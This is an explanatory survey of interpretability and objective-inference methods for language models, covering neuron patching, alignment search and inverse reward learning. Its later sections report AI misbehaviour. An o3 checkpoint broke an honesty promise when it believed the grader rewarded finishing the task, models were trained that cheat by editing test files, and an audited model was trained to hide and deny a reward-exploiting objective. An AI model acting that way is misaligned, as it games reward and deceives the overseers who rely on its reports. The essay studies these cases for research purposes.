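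In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz compared these replacements in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz measured the answer margin, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The selected neurons passed other common checks too. Their effects added up almost perfectly, and zeroing them cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

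But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their activations were nearly constant, typically about 2.5 in size and only 0.12 away from their average on the other questions. Later layers seem to rely on that constant, so zeroing the neurons does damage, but nothing suggests that they hold any information specific to Paris. They could be responding to something all the questions share, such as the two-option format.

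### Separate groups that change the same answer

A second experiment used questions whose wrong answers are informative. The company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a larger Qwen model, which changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wanted to know how much of such a group matters, and tested other neurons in three smaller models. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, the model has to identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as the killer. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

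After this patch, the model usually preferred the intermediate answer, here "Simba". Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group and looked for pairs that shared no neurons but each flipped the answer.

| Model | Questions where patching all 12 neurons flipped the answer | Of these, questions with separate subsets that each flipped it | Smallest subset that flipped the Lion King answer |
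|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 neurons |

The 12 neurons are therefore enough to change the answer, but they are often not a single indispensable unit. How much of their effect comes from carrying the intermediate answer is also unclear. Patching them from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin, so much of the effect may come from disrupting "Scar". However, patching from the matching first step also raised the intermediate answer's score, and the neurons had little effect on other questions.

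Yavuz describes these as pilot-scale results. The models are small, and the interventions affected only the last position in the prompt. The search covered only subsets of 12 neurons, chosen mainly because each seemed to matter on its own, so it may have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by the model's scores and did not check what text the model would generate. The finding that such alternatives are more common when the model is unsure depends on a cut-off that Yavuz chose after seeing some of the results.

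### Swapping one step of an algorithm

An interchange intervention tests the more specific claim that a certain part of the network holds a certain intermediate result of an algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small network that computes AND. The network has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and outputs "true" if their values add up to more than 1.8.

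| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The proposed algorithm stores each input separately, then checks that both are 1. To test whether h₁ stores the first input, we take a *base* input, such as (0, 1), and a *source* input, such as (1, 1). We run the algorithm on the base input but replace its stored first input with the one from the source. Both stored values are now 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". We then run the network on the base input but set h₁ to 0.60, its value on the source input. The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false", which disagrees with the algorithm.

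*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. There are 16 combinations of base and source here, and only this one fails, so the accuracy is 15/16, or 94%. But the algorithm outputs "true" after only four of the 16 swaps, so even a network that always answered "false" would score 75%.

The test failed because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees gives y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which equals the first input, and y₂ = 0.94h₂ − 0.34h₁, which equals the second. Swapping y₁ and then rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the network correctly outputs "true". All 16 swaps now succeed. The algorithm is then a *causal abstraction* of the network under this alignment, meaning that changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

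In a large network, nobody can guess the right rotation, so Geiger and colleagues find it by *distributed alignment search*. The researcher picks an algorithm, a layer and a number of dimensions for each intermediate result. The search keeps the network's weights fixed and gradually adjusts the rotation to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn the number of dimensions.

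The search can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answer on every input. In one task, a network sees two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm first works out whether each pair matches. Another stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in a single final step. In a trained network, Geiger and colleagues found an alignment with 100% accuracy for the first algorithm, but accuracy for the second stayed near 50%, no better than chance. When they restricted the search to groups of whole neurons, the best accuracy for the first algorithm was 60%.

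A perfect score may still mislead about what the network represents. In a language model that judged whether one sentence implied another, the researchers found a set of dimensions that seemed to encode whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second search showed that these dimensions could be split into separate representations of the two words, so the model may not have worked out the relation at that point. The matching-pairs network passed this test because its representation of "these two match" could not be split into separate representations of the two objects. Even so, a perfect alignment may not be unique. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one algorithm aligned perfectly with their XOR network.

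### Finding a pathway or opening one

The learned search looks for any direction that produces the desired output when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that this search can succeed by opening a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Its simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The network copies its input to the output through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ would affect the output but is always 0.

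Suppose we run this network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. Patching h₃ changes the output to 5, as expected. But we can also patch along a direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally. This raises their sum from 1 to 5, its value in the other run, by adding 2 to each. The hidden values are now 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch takes the difference in h₁ between the two runs, which has no influence on the output, and adds half of it to h₂, which was dormant.

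Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The right answer depends on which of two positions the repeated name occupies. They searched for a direction carrying this information inside an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and for another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They also tested each direction after removing a part of it. For the MLP direction, they removed the part that has no effect on later components, and for the residual stream direction, the part that has no effect on the main name-copying heads. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

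| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident. Many such directions exist because the layer's 3,072 internal activations feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which all the information at a given position must pass through, and checking any direction with other methods.

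Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test would also reject h₃, the neuron that does the copying. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so the part of the h₃ direction that affects the output is 0.4 in h₂ and 0.2 in h₃. Patching along this part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change.

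This figure depends on whether we scale the relevant part, which has a length of only 0.45, back up to 1. If we do, the patch moves the output all the way to 5. But scaling also restores the suspect direction's full effect through h₁ and h₂, because the relevant part of both directions points the same way. Without scaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. The objection therefore holds for this small network, where the test cannot single out the suspect direction with or without scaling. We could tell the two apart by removing only h₁, but that assumes that individual neurons are the natural units. Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that after a rotation of the hidden values, the suspect direction takes the role of h₃.

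Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as finding nothing. The model's preference for the right name can fall by a large percentage without changing any answers. If the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has halved, but the right name is still more likely. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so three components with effects of this size could together change it. In another experiment, they had learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, for instance to make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction trained on one pair shows only that some patch can produce the second answer, and that researchers should test directions on examples not used to find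 them.

Both sides agree that the patch works, but disagree about whether it reveals something about the network. Wu and colleagues call such cases facts about distributed representations, and compare the toy network to the calculation x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP layer could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, but think this is unlikely to be common. The disagreement may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model. But the MLP direction is weak evidence of how the intact GPT-2 finds the right name, because patching the whole layer did not change the answer.

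A related worry is that interventions can produce activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found this with three common methods, including the learned search, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, which shares an author with the reply. For example, suppose all the natural activations of two neurons lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. An intervention that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

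Pushing activations outside their natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that natural inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues constructed a network in which three units each push the output toward class A. Natural examples of class A activate the first or the second unit, and no natural example of either class activates the third. A standard patch adds the average difference between the classes' activations to those of a class B example. For one such example, the patch changed the answer to A, as intended, but did so by activating only the third unit.

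As a partial remedy, the researchers changed the search to also keep patched activations close to natural ones with the same intermediate results. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence between patched and natural activations without lowering accuracy. In small artificial tasks, the resulting alignments also transferred better to new classes. However, a hidden pathway may still be active even when divergence is smaller, and the researchers have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

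### When any algorithm fits

A rotation is a fairly restrictive way to match an algorithm to a network. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it, and some networks seem to store information in curved or otherwise non-linear ways. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any invertible map, they can align any algorithm with any network that meets five conditions:

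- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The first four conditions are mild for a large language model, at least approximately. The theorem covers swaps of values that real inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers use in practice. Roughly, it holds because each layer's activations still identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, work out what the algorithm would do after the swap, and write back activations that make the network give that answer. The network therefore passes every test even if it has never followed the algorithm.

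The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They repeated the matching-pairs experiment with both rotations and flexible non-linear maps. With rotations, the accuracy of the pair-comparing algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the information about each pair was in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer suggested this. In a network with random, untrained weights, the non-linear maps still reached more than 80% accuracy.

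The results for language models were more extreme. The algorithm first determined the order of the names in a sentence and then picked the right one. Non-linear maps perfectly aligned this algorithm with untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these cases, because an untrained model can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the ability. In the largest model, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task through training.

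Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that rotations reveal what the model computes, while non-linear maps add computation of their own, but they say that they cannot justify this formally. Even their rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. A researcher who allows only rotations will also miss any information the model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations when there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though there is no agreed way to trade one off against the other. The method therefore still depends on a preference for simple maps, even though it was meant to use experiments in place of a preference for simple explanations.

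Testing on new material gives some protection. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, its accuracy was low. This is good reason to think that the map had memorised its training examples. Success on new names would be better evidence, though the theorem still allows a map that succeeds on every name.

### Controls for claims about a network

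One simple control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for chance matches. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues got a similar result from the language model BERT after randomising all its weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activations better than chance.

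They propose running every analysis on both the trained network and copies with random weights, and reporting a finding only if the trained network does clearly better. For classifiers trained on activations, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Geiger and colleagues had already run a similar test on small untrained networks. Their search did no better than chance, but accuracy rose when they made the hidden layer far wider than the input, which gave the search more random structure to exploit.

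Méloux and colleagues call this control a very low bar. The perfect alignments with untrained Pythia models would fail it, because a trained model can't improve on a perfect alignment. Passing it shows that a finding reflects something produced by training, but not that the proposed explanation is right. All 85 perfect circuits in a trained XOR network might do better than a random network and still conflict with one another. The control also doesn't replace the one that exposed the 12 neurons in the capital-city questions. Those neurons mattered in a trained network, but seemed to carry no information about the particular city. The researchers therefore suggest treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, testing it against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

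Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to make their claims more precise by stating what quantity they want to measure, which kinds of intervention they allow, and which explanations would still fit their evidence equally well. For example, if replacing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses requests, researchers can claim that this intervention affects refusal on the prompts they tested, but not that the layer is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get around refusal.

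For the Lion King question, the quantity would be the margin between "Scar" and "Simba", and the intervention would be replacing the values of 12 chosen neurons at the last position with their values from the first-step question. The explanations left tied would include every subset of those neurons that flips the answer and any untested group outside the 12. A claim stated this way is much more modest than "these neurons store the fact that Simba is the main character".

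Suppose a user has tricked a model into helping with a harmful request, and a researcher wants to know what would have made it refuse. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about what would have happened in a single case like this largely unverifiable without further controlled data. That seems too strong for a specified change to the activations, because the researcher can rerun the same prompt with that change. Checking what the model would have done if it had recognised the request as harmful is much harder, because someone must first establish which activations amount to recognising harm.

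Testing the rest of the network can also break ties between circuits. The usual tests check whether a circuit is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* adds two more. A circuit is *complete* if the rest of the network cannot restore the behaviour without it, and *independent* if disturbing the rest does not destroy the behaviour. In one small network, several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but a single set of neurons scored highest on both new tests. Different ways of connecting those neurons were still tied. The author plans to choose among them by comparing weights, since every test so far had changed only the activations.

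## Testing inferred objectives in language models

Researchers now apply IRL to language models as well as to agents in small environments. They usually take versions of a model from before and after a stage of training, and look for a reward function that ranks the later version's answers above the earlier version's. To check the result, they use a training reward they already know.

### Inferring a reward from pairs of answers

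In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained several language models to write less offensive text. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, which scores how offensive a text is. They then gave each model's original and detoxified versions the same prompts and paired the answers, which were about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Each whole answer counts as one action, so there are no later rewards to discount and potential shaping does not arise.

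They assume that the reward for an answer o is a weighted sum:

R(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + …

The φs are fixed features of the text, which come from the language model's own activations, and the θs are unknown weights. If o⁺ is the detoxified model's answer and o⁻ is the original model's, the probability that o⁺ is the preferred one is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

where α is a fixed constant. With α = 1, a difference in reward of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

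As in other Bayesian IRL, the auditor starts with a prior, here a Gaussian centred on zero for each weight, and updates it on the data to get a *posterior*. Bou and colleagues add the pairs in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity by summing the logarithms of the weights' variances. A fall in this total means that the posterior has contracted and fewer reward functions remain plausible.

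For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the total was −897 after five rounds and −196 in a run with a single round. Accuracy hardly differed, with the average reward function ranking the detoxified answer higher in 75% of pairs after five rounds and in 76% after the single-round run. Bou and colleagues conclude that the extra rounds removed ambiguity that cannot be seen from accuracy alone.

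The contraction is smaller than these totals suggest. Llama-3.2-1B represents each token with 2,048 numbers, so if each number has its own weight, a fall of 701 in the total means the standard deviation of a typical weight fell by only about 16%. Exact Bayesian inference would give the same posterior whether the pairs arrived together or in five batches. The difference between the two runs must therefore come from the amount of data, the length of the optimisation or the approximations in the method.

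A more basic problem is that a posterior can contract around the wrong reward function if the right one was never among the candidates. Suppose training rewarded answers for being close to 100 words long, and a model that used to write 40 words now writes 90. An auditor who only considers reward functions that rise or fall steadily with length will infer that longer is better. More examples like this will make the auditor surer, even though the inferred function gives a 1,000-word answer a higher reward than a 100-word one.

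Bou and colleagues also use the posterior to find answers for which the inferred reward is unreliable. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the reward separated the affected answers from the others fairly well, while the toxicity score did little better than chance. The variance is therefore useful for flagging unfamiliar text, but it would not help the auditor in the length example. The reward for a 1,000-word answer is more uncertain than the reward for a 100-word one, but it is larger by the same proportion, so the auditor stays just as sure that the longer answer is better.

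### Retraining a model on the inferred reward

A stronger check is to train a model on the inferred reward, as Bou and colleagues did with the original Llama-3.2-1B. Training on the rewards from the second round onwards reduced toxicity on new prompts about as much as training on the classifier's own scores. With the first-round reward, the model learned to avoid offensive words by writing almost empty fragments such as "Edit. And". Ranking existing answers would not have exposed this flaw, because neither version of the model had given answers like these. Retraining did, because it pushed the model towards whatever the reward function scored highly.

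*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on the pairs that the current reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Its method, failure-aware IRL, adds a correction to the reward function and trains that correction only on these pairs, for example by requiring a larger gap between the two scores than for other pairs. After a small model was retrained with the corrected reward function, about 6% of its answers were toxic, compared with 9% after retraining with standard IRL and 4% with the classifier's scores.

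The stricter demands provably shrink the set of reward functions that fit, but a smaller set is not always less ambiguous. A reward function that gives two answers scores of 1 and 0 fails a demand for a gap of 2, but passes if every score is doubled. Both versions rank all answers identically, so the auditor learns nothing new about what the model prefers by excluding the first.

The table gives their results for Pythia-410M with maximum-entropy IRL. The first column measures how well the inferred reward separates preferred answers from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second gives its STARC distance from the true reward, where 0 is a perfect match.

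| Method | Separation | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using toxicity labels to find failures | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, using its own scores to find failures | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels comes closest to the true reward, but in their figures it is the farthest away, even though it separates the answers best. One possible reason is that the detoxified model will sometimes, by chance, give the more offensive of two answers, and a correct reward function would then rank the pair "wrongly". A method that gives such pairs the most weight may learn to reverse correct rankings. The version with labels does come closer to the true reward than standard IRL, but an auditor who has reliable toxicity labels already knows much of what IRL is meant to recover.

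Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, start from a formula for the effect of training. Suppose a model maximises a reward R, minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy satisfies

R(x,y) = β log[π_after(y|x)/π_before(y|x)] + c(x)

for every prompt x and answer y, where c(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, the first answer's reward is higher by log 4, or about 1.4. To estimate R, the researchers train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from a group that also contains four answers from the original.

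They tested this on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five different reward models, networks that score answers in place of human raters. The inferred reward agreed with the true one on 84% to 88% of pairs. The researchers then retrained the original model on the inferred reward and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of the model they were trying to reproduce. The retrained models won 46% to 49% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean neither was better.

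However, the formula gives a reward function for almost any two models, whatever made them different. If someone trained a model to talk like a pirate by having it copy pirate dialogue, the formula would produce a reward for pirate talk, even though the training used no reward. This is the language-model version of the result that every policy is optimal for some reward function. The formula also describes only what changed between the two models. If both are equally unlikely to insult a user, an insult gets the same reward as any other answer whose probability did not change, however strongly the models avoid insults.

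Beigi and colleagues also tried to reproduce the trained model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour some answers over others without building a separate reward model. DPO did slightly better, winning 49.6% of comparisons against 48.1% for their own method. Reproducing the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward produced it. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity. They want a reward function that explains the change in behaviour and that they can break into parts, and they don't claim to need the exact training reward.

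To break the inferred reward into parts, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They look for features that add unusually large amounts of reward in examples of known bad behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests. When they penalised those features and trained the model further, it refused 8.2% of harmless requests instead of 23.4%, and it still refused harmful ones. This is a good result for repairing a model, whether or not the model ever had the inferred reward as a goal. But the method requires examples of the bad behaviour in advance, so it can't find a problem that nobody suspects.

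Retraining can't show which goal a model has, because different reward functions can pass the test, as "get the coin" and "go right" both would in the original CoinRun levels. The test shows that the inferred reward and the true one are observationally equivalent, or nearly so, on the prompts the researchers tried. The researchers also judge success by the training reward, which in CoinRun would give the wrong prediction once the coin had moved.

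### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a language model's users and its grader favor the same answers, a reward function inferred from the model's answers can't show which of them the model serves. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two possibilities by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on those beliefs. Because a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others, they measure reward-seeking for a particular kind of task.

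The researchers train the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, to teach it what the grader prefers. Stating the preferences in a prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader and the user wanted different things, treated this as a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted. The documents describe only what each authority prefers, because if they also described AI models following those preferences, the model might simply copy that behaviour.

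An early version of the experiment showed why instilling one belief is not enough to identify a model's objective. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and started writing comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities changed their code by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers could not tell from the size of the change whom a model was trying to please.

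The full experiment therefore gives the grader and another authority, such as users, opposite preferences, and swaps them for a second copy of the model. If the grader prefers comprehensions in the first copy's documents and ordinary loops in the second's, the *grader gap* is

(rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap of zero. A general tendency to use comprehensions would raise both rates and cancel out. Both copies also get about the same amount of text in favour of each style, so the gap can't arise just because one style came up more often.

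When the researchers average over tasks and styles, they compare log odds instead of percentages. A rise from 50% to 80% and one from 98% to 99.5% both multiply the odds by about four, so they count as about equal. With plain percentages, a model that already used comprehensions almost all the time would seem not to respond to the grader.

#### Results for o3 and for models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between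 the other authorities changed comparatively little, although they should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase in the grader gap was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool before it can get the access it needs, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

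| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, even when its developers wanted the opposite. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report, also showed a much larger difference for the late checkpoint than for the early one. The separate rates are harder to interpret than the differences, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty.

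The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the test files when Redwood Research trained them to pass coding tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose less, from 2 to 15 points. This matches Redwood Research's impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so the larger gaps suggest that these models learned something broader than how to cheat on them.

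To check the method against known answers, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the right authority for all three. But on the other three main tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to the model's training, because the unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training had moved it towards users. That is plausible, but it also means that the sign of a gap doesn't reliably show whom a model mainly serves. Changes in the gap from before to after training are more informative, because any bias in the documents should affect both versions alike.

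A gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3, which may mean that the model does not seek reward or that the training did not change its beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. The upward trend in o3 comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

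Even a large and reliable gap fits more than one account of the model's objective. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish between these models, because both do what they believe the grader rewards as long as a grader is present. The two might act very differently once nobody could grade or retrain them. Means and ends may not be separable even in principle. The experiment does count against the account that the late o3 checkpoint does what its developers want regardless of the grader, which its ordinary answers could not rule out.

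### An audit with a known answer

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, exploiting errors in reward models, and asked four teams to find it. The training included invented documents describing 52 such errors, one being that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, whatever the dish. Further training taught the model to exploit these supposed errors and to deny doing so.

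Three of the four teams found the objective, according to United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*. Features from a sparse autoencoder helped auditors connect the model's odd behaviour to the documents about reward models, and in some cases searching the training data by meaning worked as well. The team that failed could only send prompts to the model and had no access to its internals or training data.

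The training data helped because the behaviour alone doesn't suggest a single cause. A model that puts chocolate in soup, writes whole numbers with a decimal place and ends its answers by recommending films seems to have three unrelated quirks. A training document that lists all three as things reward models rate highly provides a common explanation. This evidence of how the behaviour arose makes that explanation much more likely than others that fit the same answers. Auditors of an ordinary model can't expect its training data to describe its objectives so clearly.

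*AuditBench* (2026) points out that people can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that repeat the investigation, with the behaviour that the researchers implanted serving as the correct answer. This allows a fair comparison of auditing methods. But the researchers know for certain only what they trained the model to do. They need separate evidence to tell whether it acquired that objective or another that leads to the same behaviour in training.

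*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides some of that evidence. The researchers repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and published the model. It learned about all the supposed errors from the documents, but the researchers left five out of the later training, which rewarded it for exploiting the rest. The model also exploited those five more often after this training, so it had learned more than a list of separate habits. This did not happen when they used a simpler method that only imitated high-scoring answers, so two models with the same intended objective can end up different.

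The replicated model was also harder to audit from the outside. Asking the original model to write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about reward models in 1.2% of attempts, and having it continue a description of a strangely behaved assistant did so in 11.4%. These methods almost never worked on the replicated model after its training in concealment. The researchers did find a sparse autoencoder feature that was active both when the model exploited the supposed errors and when it processed the documents describing them, which suggests that the model connects the two. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and nobody has tested whether it would lead an auditor to the answer.

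The five omitted errors are consistent with two objectives. The model may have learned to satisfy reward models' preferences, or to do whatever those documents describe. To distinguish between these, Sheshadri and colleagues used invented news articles to describe a preference that was not in the documents, and varied whose preference it was. The replicated model followed the preference only slightly more often when it was attributed to a reward model than when it was attributed to someone else, and the difference was within the margin of error. In the original model, that difference grew by 11 percentage points over training, which is better evidence that its objective concerns reward models specifically.

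In *When Are Concealment Features Learned?*, Hoffend ran a similar test on the replicated model. The model's answers matched the stated preference 80.0% of the time when it was attributed to reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers. The test was crude. For example, it counted any answer with more than three line breaks as using bullet points. It also included no prompts without a stated preference, so many answers may have matched by accident. The three groups' preferences never conflicted, so a model whose only objective was to please reward models might have matched the other groups' preferences by assuming that reward models shared them. Still, neither experiment found clear evidence that the replicated model gives reward models special weight. An auditor who concluded that the model's objective is to please reward models would have named the objective the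 researchers tried to implant, but might be wrong about the one the model has.

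## What would make it true that a model has the inferred goal

Two auditors could know everything a model would do and everything that happens inside it, and still disagree about whether its goal is to please reward models, because they disagree about what it means to have a goal. *Interpretationists* hold that a model has whatever goal makes the best sense of it, so two accounts that make equally good sense of it in every possible case are equally true. *Representational realists* hold that a goal is a state inside the model that represents an outcome and steers action towards it. On this view, one account can be right and the other wrong even if both predict the same behaviour in every possible case. *Sceptics* deny that there is an objective measure of what a model's goal is, or of whether it has one.

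### Goals as the best interpretation

The best-known interpretationist is probably the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett argues that to have beliefs and desires is just to be reliably predictable in this way.

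This seems to count too many things as having goals. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and the lectern does stay put. Dennett replies that this interpretation doesn't help us predict anything new, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match. The reward function that gives 0 for whatever a policy does and −1 for everything else has the same fault.

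Simple devices are a harder case, because the intentional stance helps a little with them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of interpretationism might imply that thermometers have beliefs and desires, and that such cases could motivate further conditions. Dennett doesn't add any, and accepts that a thermostat has a very thin version of our beliefs and desires, with no sharp line separating it from us.

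In Dennett's best argument, Martians know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without supposing that the stockbroker wants anything. They can foresee each movement the broker makes to order 500 shares by telephone, but they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, the CoinRun agent makes a different series of jumps in every level, and "it goes right" describes what they have in common.

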